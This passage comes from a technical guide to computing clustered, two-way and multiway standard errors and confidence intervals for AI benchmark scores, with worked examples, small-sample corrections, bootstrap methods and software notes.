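The 95% interval for DROP is plus or minus 2.6 points instead of 0.9. A two-point lead over a fixed target would be statistically significant with the narrower interval but not with the wider one. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading comprehension benchmarks are probably too narrow.

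DROP's ratio is higher than RACE-H's because DROP has about five times as many questions per passage, and its scores on questions about the same passage are more correlated. If DROP kept its rho of 0.54 but had only 3.3 questions per passage, as RACE-H does, clustering would raise its standard error by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3. The factor would also be about 1.5 if DROP kept its 16.4 questions per passage but had RACE-H's rho of 0.09.

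The implied rho for DROP is probably somewhat too high, because unequal cluster sizes also increase the design effect. MGSM's lower rho is still surprising, since each of its clusters contains the same problem in ten languages. One possible reason is that a model often solved a problem in one language but failed in another where it was weaker.

These results are from 2024, and rho depends on the model as well as the benchmark. For example, a current model that is equally good in all ten languages would have a higher rho on MGSM, because it would tend to get a problem right in all of them or wrong in all of them. Evaluators should therefore recompute the clustered standard error for each model instead of multiplying the ordinary one by Miller's ratios.

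### Repeated answers to the same item

Evaluators often run a model several times on each item because its answers vary from run to run. The answers to one item form a cluster, since they all depend on how hard that item is for the model.

In the earlier example, a model has a 90% chance of success on 50 items and a 30% chance on the other 50. If it answers each item ten times, treating the 1,000 answers as separate items gives a standard error of √(0.24 / 1,000), or 1.5 points. This is too small for the wider population of items and too large for these exact items, for which the correct standard errors, computed earlier, are 3.2 and 1.2 points respectively.

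For the wider population of items, the pooled formula understates the standard error more as the evaluator collects more answers per item. With 1,000 answers per item, it gives 0.15 points, but the true standard error cannot fall below 3.0 points because the benchmark has only 100 items.

Clustering on the item accounts for correlation among answers to the same item. If every item has K answers, each item's residuals sum to K times the difference between its average score and the overall score. Squaring that sum gives a factor of K², which cancels because the formula divides by the square of the total number of answers. The result is the same as averaging the answers to each item first and treating the averages as ordinary item scores, which is the method Miller recommends. If the items also belong to families, the evaluator only needs to cluster on the family, because each family contains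 all the answers to its items.

Averaging several answers to each item reduces the variance of the score, but only up to a limit. In an example by Miller, the chances of success on different items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Collecting two answers per item instead of one reduces the variance by a third, four answers reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

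In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, each of 120 prompts received 20 answers, five from each of four models. The correlation between answers to the same prompt (rho) was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers estimated an average only as precisely as 407 independent answers would.

Repeated verdicts from models that grade other models' output can be even more alike. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item on the VerifyBench benchmark. Rho ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings of an item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across all the settings in the study, treating the ratings as independent typically made the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.7.

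Safety reports should state whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur discusses the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. For one of those four prompts, only about half of the sampled responses were more harmful than the refusal. The card does not give the total number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what users would experience, or its standard error.

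### Clusters of unequal size

When clusters differ in size, the benchmark score has two possible definitions. The item-weighted score gives every item the same weight, and the cluster-weighted score is the average of the cluster averages. In SWE-bench Verified, item weighting gives the Django repository 46% of the weight and Flask 0.2%. Cluster weighting gives each of the 12 repositories 8.3%. If a model solved 80% of the Django tasks and 60% of the tasks in every other repository, its item-weighted score would be 69% and its cluster-weighted score 62%.

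The item-weighted score estimates the chance of success on a random item, and the cluster-weighted score estimates the average success rate on a random source. The two scores agree on average only if performance is unrelated to cluster size. Anglin notes a similar choice for categories of text, where weighting every text equally represents the sample better but lets large categories dominate.

Item weighting is appropriate when cluster sizes reflect how often users will meet each kind of item. Cluster weighting is better when the sizes are accidental, for example because a script could generate more variants of some templates than of others. The evaluator should choose before seeing the scores, since the choice can change a ranking. De Silva and colleagues scored models on the 5,180 DiagnosticIQ questions that ask for the most relevant maintenance action:

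| Model | Equal weight per question | Equal weight per rule | Equal weight per equipment type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 75.9% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 75.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 73.8% | 72.1% |

Gemini scores higher than GPT-5.4 with the first two weightings and lower with the third. One type of equipment, air handling units, accounts for 58% of the questions in the full benchmark.

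Each score needs its own standard error, and the procedure at the start of this section gives the one for the item-weighted score. A large cluster affects that standard error strongly, because the formula squares each cluster's residual sum, which is the cluster's size times the distance of its average from the overall mean. For the cluster-weighted score, the evaluator treats each of the C cluster averages as a single observation and divides their standard deviation by √C. In DiagnosticIQ, the accuracies on different rules had an average standard deviation of 0.222. Dividing by √118 gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points and a 95% interval of about plus or minus 4 points. De Silva and colleagues report intervals averaging plus or minus 4.14 points, 3.2 times as wide as those that treat questions as independent.

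A ratio of 3.2 implies a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample size of about 500. An effective size of 500 is more credible than the 130 that De Silva and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper, which would require accuracy to vary nearly twice as much between rules.

### Software

An evaluator can compute the item-weighted interval in a statistics package that offers clustered standard errors for regression, by regressing the item scores on a constant alone. Miller derives the formula the same way. According to *Non-Robustness of the Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), most empirical economics papers rely on Stata's cluster option, which includes a small-sample adjustment.

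Inspect, an open-source framework for AI evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has the method built in. The latest version in UK AISI's *Changelog* is 0.3.287, of 31 October 2026. Most of Inspect's scorers report an unclustered standard error by default, so the evaluator has to request the clustered one. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the reference page for these functions, lists three that accept a cluster label:

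| Function | Output | Treatment of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| stderr | Standard error | Clustered formula |
| ci | Confidence interval | Clustered formula and t distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, or a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters |
| ci_wilson | Wilson interval for 0/1 scores | Effective sample size from the clustered variance, and t distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom |

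The separate function bootstrap_stderr has no cluster option.

The Wilson interval has a weakness that matters for safety tests. If the score is exactly 0% or 100%, the clustered variance is zero and can't be used to estimate the effective sample size, so Inspect uses the full number of items. If a model produces no harmful output on 100 prompts from ten families, the upper limit is below 5%. If each family counted as only one item, the upper limit would be about 34%.

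Inspect calls repeated runs epochs and, by default, correctly averages the answers to each item before computing a standard error. Evaluators can turn this step off, according to the accompanying guide, UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*. The stderr function then receives every answer as a separate score and makes the pooling error described above, unless the evaluator supplies an item label as the cluster. Inspect's grouped function can also compute a cluster-weighted score, but a clustered stderr reported next to it is still the standard error of the item-weighted score.

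The guide's example of clustering is a poor one to copy. It clusters GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by categories such as physics and chemistry. A new version of GPQA would presumably cover the same sciences, so the categories are fixed. There are also too few of them for a reliable standard error.

All three functions accept only one cluster label per item. An evaluator could join two labels into one, but this groups only items that share both labels and can miss most of the correlation. For crossed dimensions, the evaluator has to export the item scores from Inspect and compute the interval with other software.

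## Computing an interval with two or more overlapping sets of groups

A safety benchmark might combine several dangerous topics with several framings, such as a direct question, a role-play and an appeal to authority. A model may respond similarly to two prompts because they share a topic or because they share a framing, so clustering by topic alone or framing alone misses some related pairs.

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2011), in *Robust Inference With Multiway Clustering*, allow for both kinds of similarity by combining ordinary one-way variances. They support the method mainly with simulations. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2018), in *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering*, later proved that the method's variance estimate approaches the true variance as the number of clusters grows in every dimension.

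### Keeping the pairs that share a group

The one-way method adds up the residual products of all ordered pairs of items in the same cluster, including each item paired with itself, and treats all other products as zero. The two-way method keeps a product if the items share a cluster in either dimension:

two-way variance = (1 / n²) × (sum of residual products over all ordered pairs that share at least one cluster).

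The evaluator doesn't have to go through the pairs one by one. V(framing), the one-way variance clustered by framing, contains every pair that shares a framing, and V(topic) contains every pair that shares a topic. Their sum counts pairs that share both twice, so the evaluator subtracts those pairs once:

two-way variance = V(framing) + V(topic) − V(intersection).

V(intersection) is the one-way variance computed with the joined label, such as "role-play, weapons", as the cluster. With one score per combination, it is practically the same as the independent-items variance. If the model answers each prompt several times, all answers to the same prompt fall in one cluster. The evaluator then has to subtract the clustered variance, because subtracting the independent-items variance would leave the covariances between those answers counted twice.

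The method assumes that two items are uncorrelated if they share neither a framing nor a topic. Items that share either one can have any pattern of correlation. The formula also works when some combinations are missing, and it gives the right answer for nested dimensions. If each template belongs to only one topic, the intersection of template and topic is the same as the template, so the template and intersection terms cancel and V(topic) remains.

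### A worked example

The following table of invented data shows a model's responses to five topics, each in four framings, with 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. The model complied with 8 of the 20 prompts, so the mean is 0.40. Each 1 has a residual of 0.6 and each 0 has a residual of −0.4.

| Framing | Topic A | Topic B | Topic C | Topic D | Topic E | Sum of residuals | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
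| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| **Sum of residuals** | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −1.6 | | |
| **Square** | 1.96 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.56 | | |

1. The squares for the framings add up to 10. Dividing by 20² = 400 gives V(framing) = 0.025.
2. The squares for the topics add up to 5.2, so V(topic) = 0.013.
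3. Each combination has one item, so the intersection uses the 20 squared residuals. They add up to 8 × 0.36 + 12 × 0.16 = 4.8, so V(intersection) = 0.012.
4. The two-way variance is 0.025 + 0.013 − 0.012 = 0.026.

Cameron and colleagues apply the small-sample factor for one-way clustering to each term separately. Here the factors are 4/3 for framings, 5/4 for topics and 20/19 for the intersection.

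| Clustering | Variance | Standard error | Standard error with factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent items) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| Topic | 0.013 | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Framing | 0.025 | 0.158 | 0.183 |
| Framing and topic | 0.026 | 0.161 | 0.192 |

In this table, most of the similarity comes from the framings. Adding the topics raises the variance by only V(topic) − V(intersection), which is 0.001 without the factors.

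The 95% interval would be 0.40 plus or minus 0.61, using a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is the smaller number of clusters minus one. This interval covers every possible compliance rate, so a real evaluation would need a much larger table.

### The target variance on a full grid

If every row of a grid meets every column exactly once, there is a simple formula for the variance that the two-way method tries to estimate. Hounyo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Inference for Two-Way Clustered Data*, derive it by splitting each score into four parts:

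score = overall mean + row deviation + column deviation + remainder.

The row deviation is a row's expected score minus the overall mean, and the column deviation is the same for a column. The remainder includes any effect specific to that combination of row and column, plus the randomness in the model's answer. All the deviations and remainders are uncorrelated with one another.

The benchmark score averages these parts over N rows and T columns. It therefore contains an average of N row deviations, an average of T column deviations and an average of NT remainders. Averaging uncorrelated quantities divides their variance by their number, so

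variance of the score = row variance / N + column variance / T + remaining variance / (NT).

Take a benchmark that puts 440 requests into 20 rewritings, as SORRY-Bench does, and suppose that the model refuses 60% of the prompts. The variance of a single score is 0.24. Assume that it divides as follows:

| Part | Variance of a single score | Divided by | Contribution to the variance of the average |
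|---|---|---|---|
| Requests (rows) | 0.08 | 440 | 0.000182 |
| Rewritings (columns) | 0.02 | 20 | 0.001000 |
| Remainder | 0.14 | 8,800 | 0.000016 |

The contributions add up to 0.0012, which gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Because there are only 20 rewritings, they account for more than four fifths of the variance of the average, though only a twelfth of the variance of a single score. Adding requests would barely reduce the standard error, which would still be 3.2 points with an unlimited number of them.

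Clustering by request gives a standard error of only 1.4 points in this example because it omits the column variance. One-way clustering measures how much the requests' average scores differ. Each request appears in the same 20 rewritings, so an unusually effective set of rewritings would lower all 440 averages by about the same amount and leave the differences between them unchanged. If the score is normally distributed, a 95% interval based on 1.4 points contains the target only about 57% of the time.

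The same reasoning shows what each term of the two-way formula estimates on a full grid:

| Term | Approximate expected value |
|---|---|
| V(row) | row variance / N + remaining variance / (NT) |
| V(column) | column variance / T + remaining variance / (NT) |
| V(intersection) | (row variance + column variance + remaining variance) / (NT) |

Adding V(row) and V(column) counts the remaining variance twice. Subtracting V(intersection) removes the extra copy, but also removes a small part of the row and column variances. This part is negligible for large grids but not for small ones.

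In the 4 by 5 table, an analysis of variance estimates the row variance at 0.108, the column variance at 0.050 and the remaining variance at 0.125. With these values, the target formula gives a standard error of 0.208, compared with 0.192 from the two-way estimator with its small-sample factors.

Missing the column variance is correct if the columns are fixed, as MGSM's ten languages are when they are themselves the target.

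### How much the second dimension matters in practice

Cameron and colleagues tested the method on the earnings of about 1.36 million women in the United States between 1979 and 1999. In each of 2,000 simulations, they invented a policy that had no effect on earnings but whose values were correlated within states and within years. They then checked for an effect using a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time.

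| Clustering | False positives |
|---|---|
| None | 91.6% |
| Combination of state and year | 19.8% |
| State | 16.2% |
| Year | 10.2% |
| State and year (two-way) | 7.2% |

Two-way clustering did best, and part of its remaining excess came from using the normal distribution's critical value of 1.96 with only 21 years. Clustering by the combination of state and year, as an evaluator does by joining two labels into one, did worse than clustering by either alone.

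Clustering on the wrong dimension can be no better than ignoring clusters. In another simulation by Cameron and colleagues, with 100 clusters in each of two dimensions, one variable was correlated only within clusters of the second dimension. Tests of its effect gave false positives 10.5% of the time with no clustering, 11.2% with clustering on the first dimension and 6.9% with clustering on both.

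Some studies of language models use this method. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) examined how a person's ideology, race and age affect language models' answers, using 116 survey questions and 2,700 biographical profiles. Nearly every profile could be paired with every question, giving up to 313,200 combinations, so treating the answers as independent would greatly overstate how much information they contain. With standard errors clustered by question and profile, the large effect of ideology remained significant, but several of the small effects of race and age did not.

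The correction was much smaller in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which 38 models took a 60-task graduate economics exam. The main estimate, −0.1235, had a standard error of 0.0256 when clustered by task and 0.0267 when clustered by task and model. One likely reason is that the analysis gave each model its own baseline, which removes the differences between the models' average scores. Cameron and colleagues observed that such baselines mainly reduce the correlation within clusters. A plain benchmark score has no such baselines, so the small difference in this study doesn't justify ignoring a second set of groups elsewhere.

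### Three or more dimensions

A benchmark might also translate each framed request into several languages. If the evaluator treats requests, framings and languages as sampled, the variance has seven terms:

three-way variance = V(request) + V(framing) + V(language)
− V(request and framing) − V(request and language) − V(framing and language)
+ V(request, framing and language).

Each term is an ordinary one-way variance, with the named labels joined into one. The signs ensure that every related pair counts exactly once:

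| Dimensions the two items share | Single-label terms | Two-label terms | Three-label term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

For any number of dimensions, the evaluator adds the terms with an odd number of labels and subtracts those with an even number. D dimensions require 2^D − 1 terms, so four dimensions need 15 and five need 31. An earlier draft of the paper, *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering* (2008), notes that going through all the pairs directly may be faster with many dimensions.

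More dimensions also require more clusters. With D dimensions of G clusters each, about D / G of all pairs share a cluster, so the method sets fewer products to zero. As a rule of thumb, Cameron and colleagues suggest that if G clusters are enough for one-way clustering, D × G in each dimension should be enough for D-way clustering. If one dimension needs 40 clusters, a three-way analysis would need about 120 requests, 120 framings and 120 languages. Few benchmarks have that many languages, which is another reason to decide first whether the languages are fixed.

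### Negative variance estimates

A one-way variance can't be negative, because it is a sum of squares. The two-way estimate involves a subtraction and can be negative. Suppose a model complies with technical requests only in academic framings and with personal requests only in role-plays. With two topics and two framings of each kind, the results can form a checkerboard:

| Framing | Technical 1 | Personal 1 | Technical 2 | Personal 2 |
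|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Role-play 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Academic 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Role-play 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mean is 0.5, and every row and column has two successes and two failures. The residuals therefore sum to zero in every row and column, so V(framing) and V(topic) are both zero. The 16 squared residuals add up to 4, which gives V(intersection) = 4 / 16² = 0.0156. The two-way variance is 0 + 0 − 0.0156 = −0.0156, which has no real square root to use as a standard error.

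Negative estimates can also occur by chance. If all scores are unrelated and normally distributed, the formula without small-sample factors gives a negative variance for about 21% of 4 by 4 grids and 5% of 10 by 10 grids. With separate factors for each term, these shares fall to about 12% and 3%, because the intersection term has the smallest factor. In the experience of Cameron and colleagues, the problem is rare and mainly affects data with very few clusters and no real need to cluster on a second dimension.

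There are three common remedies, shown here without small-sample factors:

| Remedy | Standard error, 4 by 5 table | Standard error, checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue fix | 0.161 (unchanged) | 0 |
| Two-term estimator | 0.195 | 0 |
| Largest of the three one-way standard errors | 0.158 | 0.125 |

The eigenvalue fix comes from regressions that estimate several coefficients at once. It replaces any negative eigenvalue in the matrix of their variances and covariances with zero. A benchmark score is a single number, so its matrix has one entry, the variance, which is also its only eigenvalue. The fix therefore changes a negative variance to zero. The software no longer reports an error, but the interval has no width, so the fix is unsuitable for a single score.

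The two-term estimator leaves out the subtraction and uses V(framing) + V(topic), which can't be negative. Davezies and colleagues introduced an estimator of this kind, and their simulations suggest that it may perform much better than the usual one when there are few clusters. However, it counts the remaining variance twice. If all items are independent, the estimated variance is about double the true value, and the standard error is about 41% too large. The error is negligible when the shared effects dominate, as in the example with 440 requests and 20 rewritings, where both estimators give about 3.5 points. The two-term estimator still fails on the checkerboard, because both of its terms are zero.

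Another option is to use the largest of the standard errors clustered by framing, by topic and by their intersection. The 2008 draft suggests a similar fallback that uses only the first two, but both are zero in the checkerboard. Including the intersection solves this problem. When the two-way variance is negative, V(intersection) is larger than the other two terms combined, so the standard error clustered by intersection is always the largest. With one score per combination, it is practically the same as the independent-items standard error.

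The largest one-way standard error is too small if both dimensions matter. If rows and columns contribute equally and the remainder is negligible, it captures only half the variance and is about 29% too small. It therefore works better as a lower limit on the two-way standard error than as a replacement for it. A sensible rule is to report the largest of the two-way standard error and the three one-way standard errors. This rule also replaces two-way estimates that are positive but implausibly close to zero.

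None of these remedies accounts for the shape of the estimate's distribution, which may not be normal for data like the checkerboard. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Analytic inference with two-way clustering*, propose a simple fix for both problems. In large samples, their tests match the usual ones if the estimate is normally distributed and are conservative otherwise.

### Software

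Several statistics packages compute two-way standard errors from a regression of the item scores on a constant alone. The input is a table with one row per score and one column per label. The package forms the intersections itself.

| Software | How to request two-way clustering | Small-sample factor | Result for the 4 by 5 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| sandwich (R) | `vcovCL(model, cluster = ~ framing + topic)` | Separate for each term | 0.192 |
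| fixest (R) | `vcov = ~ framing + topic` | One for all terms, based on the dimension with the fewest clusters | 0.186 |
| vcemway (Stata) | `vcemway regress score, cluster(framing topic)` | Chosen by the user | 0.161 to 0.192 |

The differences come only from the small-sample factors. By default, fixest multiplies the whole two-way variance by 4/3 because framing has the fewest clusters. It can also use separate factors, which would give 0.192. With dozens of clusters in each dimension, the choice hardly matters, but evaluators should report which software and settings they used.

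The sandwich package accepts any number of dimensions. According to R Documentation's *Clustered Covariance Matrix Estimation*, its clustered covariance function returns only a variance matrix, so the evaluator has to take the square root and choose the multiplier for the interval. The fixest package also computes the interval, by default using a t distribution based on the dimension with the fewest clusters.

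Stata has had built-in multiway clustering since version 18. In Stata's own example, the option `vce(cluster ind_code occ_code)` clusters wages by industry and occupation. For older versions, Gu and Yoo (2019) describe an add-on, `vcemway`, that works with any estimation command that offers one-way clustering.

The eigenvalue fix is optional in sandwich (`fix = TRUE`), but vcemway applies it automatically and displays a warning. An evaluator who sees this warning for a single benchmark score should replace the resulting standard error of zero with the largest one-way standard error.

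Missing labels can make the result invalid without producing an error. Gu and Yoo point out that if some items lack a label in the first dimension and others lack one in the second, a program that computes the terms separately will use a different set of items for each term. Their command avoids this by dropping every item with a missing label, but that also changes the benchmark score. If an item has no label because it was not made from a template, the evaluator should give it a unique label. Giving all these items the same label, such as "none", would treat them as one large family.

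Two-way clustering also misses some related observations when both labels come from the same list. In Gu and Yoo's example of trade between countries, the pairs Australia–USA and USA–UK both involve the United States, but it comes second in one pair and first in the other, so the pairs match on neither the first label nor the second. The same happens when evaluators compare two models' answers side by side and label each comparison by its first and second model. They need a method for paired observations, which allows for correlation between any two comparisons that share a model in either position.

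## Correcting for few or unequal groups

The one-way and two-way formulas need many clusters of fairly similar size. With few clusters, or with one that supplies half of the items, their intervals tend to be too narrow. MacKinnon (2026) argues in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* that differences between the clusters matter as well as their number, and that it is a severe over-simplification to say 42 clusters are enough, as some textbooks have.

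### Why the standard error is too small

The formulas measure residuals from the benchmark score, which includes each cluster's own items. Suppose a cluster holds a share w of all items and happens to have ten more correct answers than expected. These answers raise the benchmark score enough to add 10w to the number of correct answers it predicts for the cluster, so the cluster's residuals add up to only 10(1 − w). This sum is nine if the cluster holds a tenth of the items. If it holds half, the sum is five, and its square is a quarter of the correct value.

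With C clusters of equal size, the variance estimate averages (C − 1) / C of the true variance, and multiplying it by C / (C − 1) corrects this. The correction isn't enough when cluster sizes are unequal. MacKinnon compares two samples of 20 clusters, 19 of which have 500 observations each. If the last cluster has 10 observations, inference may be quite reliable, since the sample is almost the same as 19 equal clusters. If the last cluster has 10,000, every method is likely to be very unreliable. For a benchmark score whose cluster averages all have the same variance, the corrected estimate would average 99.7% of the true variance in the first case and 31% in the second. For SWE-bench Verified, with its actual repository sizes and a rho of 0.03, it would average 56%.

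A variance estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a particular sample, because each cluster contributes only one squared sum. With eight equal clusters and normally distributed cluster averages, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 53% of the true variance. Intervals are too narrow whenever the estimate is low, and a multiplier of 1.96 gives coverage of only about 91% rather than 95%.

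In two-way clustering, the dimension with fewer clusters limits how reliably the variance can be estimated. If the earlier example with 440 requests had 8 framings instead of 20 rewritings, the benchmark would contain 3,520 items and have a standard error of 5.2 points. The evaluator would have to estimate most of the variance from only 8 framing averages.

### Larger critical values

The simplest correction is to use the t multiplier from the earlier examples. It has C − 1 degrees of freedom when items are grouped along one dimension into C clusters, and min(G, H) − 1 when they are grouped along two dimensions into G and H clusters. For a 95% interval with one dimension, the multiplier is 3.18 with four clusters, 2.36 with eight, 2.09 with twenty and 2.01 with fifty. The benchmark with 8 framings has 7 degrees of freedom, however many requests it contains, so its interval extends 12.3 points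 to each side instead of the 10.2 given by the normal multiplier of 1.96.

For one-way clustering, the t distribution is exact if the clusters are the same size and their averages are normally distributed with the same variance. MacKinnon also cites a 2011 proof for a fixed number of clusters, but it requires the correlation within each cluster to fade as the cluster grows, which is not plausible for variants of one template.

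There is no such result for two-way clustering. *Wild Bootstrap and Asymptotic Inference with Multiway Clustering* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2020) proves that the distribution of the usual two-way t-statistic approaches normal as the number of clusters in both dimensions grows. The proof covers data with row or column effects, data with correlation only inside the intersections, and independent data, but not all the degenerate cases in between. It also assumes that clusters in each dimension come from the same distribution. *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (Yap, 2023) proves a similar result for clusters with different distributions. Neither proof establishes how well the t distribution works with eight framings.

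### CR2 and the jackknife

Two other estimators undo the shrinkage of the residuals. CR2, which MacKinnon calls CV2, divides each cluster's squared residual sum by 1 − w before adding them up. The delete-one-cluster jackknife, or CV3, makes a larger correction:

1. Leave out one cluster and recompute the benchmark score.
2. Subtract the full score from the result and square the difference.
3. Do the same for every other cluster and add up the squares.
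4. Multiply the sum by (C − 1) / C.

For a benchmark score, steps 1 to 3 amount to dividing each cluster's squared residual sum by (1 − w)², adding the results, and dividing the total by n². When all clusters are the same size, CR2 and the jackknife equal the usual estimate with its small-sample factor. In the reading test with ten passages of four questions, for example, all three standard errors are 11.3 points.

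They differ when family sizes are unequal. Suppose a benchmark has one family of 50 items and five families of 10. A model gets 40 items right in the large family and 9, 6, 5, 3 and 2 in the small ones, for a score of 65%. The residual sums are 7.5 for the large family and 2.5, −0.5, −1.5, −3.5 and −4.5 for the small ones, in the same order. The square of the large family's sum is 56.25, and the squares of the small families' sums total 41.25.

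| Method | Corrected sum of squares | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval | Average estimate as share of true variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | (56.25 + 41.25) × 6/5 = 117 | 10.8 points | 2.57 | ±28 points | 52% |
| CR2 | 56.25/0.5 + 41.25/0.9 = 158 | 12.6 points | 3.3 | ±42 points | 70% |
| Jackknife | (56.25/0.25 + 41.25/0.81) × 5/6 = 230 | 15.2 points | 2.57 | ±39 points | 102% |

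The last column assumes that all family averages have the same variance. The two wider intervals extend past 100%, which suggests that six families this unequal are not enough to estimate the score with useful precision.

CR2 has a larger multiplier here because evaluators usually combine it with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom. A chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom has a variance of 2/k times its squared mean. Satterthwaite's method works out the same ratio for the variance estimate and solves for k. Six equal families would give k = 5, but these six give only 2.8, because the estimate depends so heavily on one family. For the 12 repositories of SWE-bench Verified, k is 3.3 and the multiplier rises from 2.2 to 3.0. (These values come from the simplest version, which assumes independent items. Another version allows for a common correlation within clusters.)

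CR2 is exactly unbiased if the items are independent and have equal variances, but an evaluator who expects this doesn't need to cluster. When items in a family are strongly correlated, CR2 can be much too small, as the table shows. Its Satterthwaite correction is limited to one-way clustering. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, know of no method for calculating these degrees of freedom under two-way clustering.

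The jackknife has a stronger guarantee. According to the 2024 paper, Bruce Hansen proved that a slightly larger version, which omits step 4, is never too small on average. In the worst case, intervals from the usual formula can have zero coverage, whereas the Cauchy distribution sets a lower bound on coverage for Hansen's version. This bound is weak because the Cauchy distribution is the t distribution with one degree of freedom, whose 95% multiplier is 12.7.

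Simulations of other estimators suggest that the jackknife does much better than this worst case. *Variance Inference Beyond the Sandwich for Asymptotically Linear Estimators with Second-Order Remainders* (2026) reports that, with ten clusters, coverage was 87.8% for the usual method and about 95% for the jackknife. In *Optimal estimation of generalized causal effects in cluster-randomized trials with multiple outcomes* (2026), the jackknife raised coverage from 85.0% to 95.2% in one design with 30 clusters. Both papers study quantities more complicated than a mean, so the gain for a benchmark with equal families would be smaller.

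Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, show that the relative bias of both the usual estimator and the jackknife shrinks in proportion to 1/C, where C is the number of clusters. They propose a correction whose bias shrinks in proportion to 1/C². However, this correction can produce a negative variance if very few clusters receive a treatment. No method performed best in all of their simulations.

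None of these corrections solves the problem of a single huge cluster. In MacKinnon's example with 10,000 observations in one of 20 clusters, the jackknife variance estimate would average 101% of the true variance, but about 94% of the estimate would come from one squared number. An evaluator could instead give every cluster the same weight. *Non-Robustness of the Cluster-Robust Inference* proves that a reweighted estimator of this kind gives valid intervals in large samples even if a few clusters are extremely large. MacKinnon advises against reweighting mechanically because it gives tiny clusters a large influence. Reweighting a benchmark also replaces the item-weighted score with a cluster-weighted one.

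### The wild cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap creates many artificial datasets from the real one and uses the variation among them to judge uncertainty. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in place and randomly reverses the direction of its deviation. To test whether a model's true accuracy could be 50%, an evaluator would proceed as follows:

1. Compute the t-statistic, which is the score minus 50%, divided by the clustered standard error.
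2. Subtract 0.5 from every item's score and add up the results within each cluster.
3. Multiply each cluster's sum by 1 or −1, chosen at random.
4. Compute the t-statistic for these artificial sums in the same way as for the real ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics that are farther from zero than the real one.

The 95% interval contains every candidate accuracy with a p-value of at least 0.05. This restricted version generates the artificial data as if the candidate accuracy were true. It often performs better than an unrestricted version, which measures deviations from the observed score.

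For one-way clustering, a 2019 proof cited by MacKinnon shows that the method is valid as the number of clusters grows. For a plain mean, the restricted test is also essentially exact with few clusters if each cluster is as likely to fall above the mean as below it by any given amount. That assumption is reasonable for scores near 50% but not for a safety test with a 1% failure rate, where a cluster can be far above the average but not far below it. Five clusters also have only 32 combinations of signs, which give at most 16 different sizes of t-statistic, so the p-value moves in steps of about 6 percentage points. Pesaran and Xie note that with 12 clusters or fewer, random multipliers with six possible values can work better than 1 and −1.

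When items are grouped by both framing and topic, the evaluator can reverse signs by framing, by topic or by combination of the two, but none of these choices reproduces the similarity within both kinds of group. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2020) nevertheless prove that reversing signs by combination gives valid tests in large samples in all the cases they cover, as long as the t-statistic uses the usual three-term variance. Reversing signs by framing is valid if framings matter, but not in general if only topics do. They find no theoretical reason for these tests to approach the correct error rate faster than ordinary t-tests, but their simulations suggest that these tests are usually more reliable.

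*Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering* (2026) develops a wild bootstrap that is valid in four of the five possible types of large-sample behaviour. It also proves that no method can be reliable throughout the fifth without further assumptions.

### Resampling clusters, rows and columns

The best-known bootstrap for one-way clustering, and the one that Inspect offers, draws C whole clusters at random with replacement and recomputes the score. It doesn't correct for having few clusters. If all clusters have the same size, the variance of the resampled scores equals the uncorrected clustered variance, which is 10% too small on average with ten clusters. In the simulation with ten clusters described above, two bootstrap intervals had coverages of 87.0% and 85.8%, slightly worse than the usual method. Qiu also found that resampling whole sources could fail on GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench.

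The pigeonhole bootstrap extends this idea to two dimensions:

1. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random with replacement.
2. Draw as many columns as the table has in the same way.
3. Keep each score where a drawn row meets a drawn column. If the row came up twice and the column three times, count the score six times.
4. Compute the average, and repeat the procedure thousands of times. The standard deviation of the averages is the standard error.

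On a full grid, algebra gives the pigeonhole variance without resampling. It is the sum of V(row), V(column) and a third term, which is the sum of the squared remainders from the earlier four-part split divided by the squared number of items. All three terms are sums of squares, so the variance can't be negative. In the earlier table of 4 framings and 5 topics, the variance is 0.025 + 0.013 + 0.004 = 0.042, which gives a standard error of 0.204, compared with 0.192 from the two-way formula with its small-sample factors. For the checkerboard, where that formula gave a negative variance, the pigeonhole standard error is 0.125.

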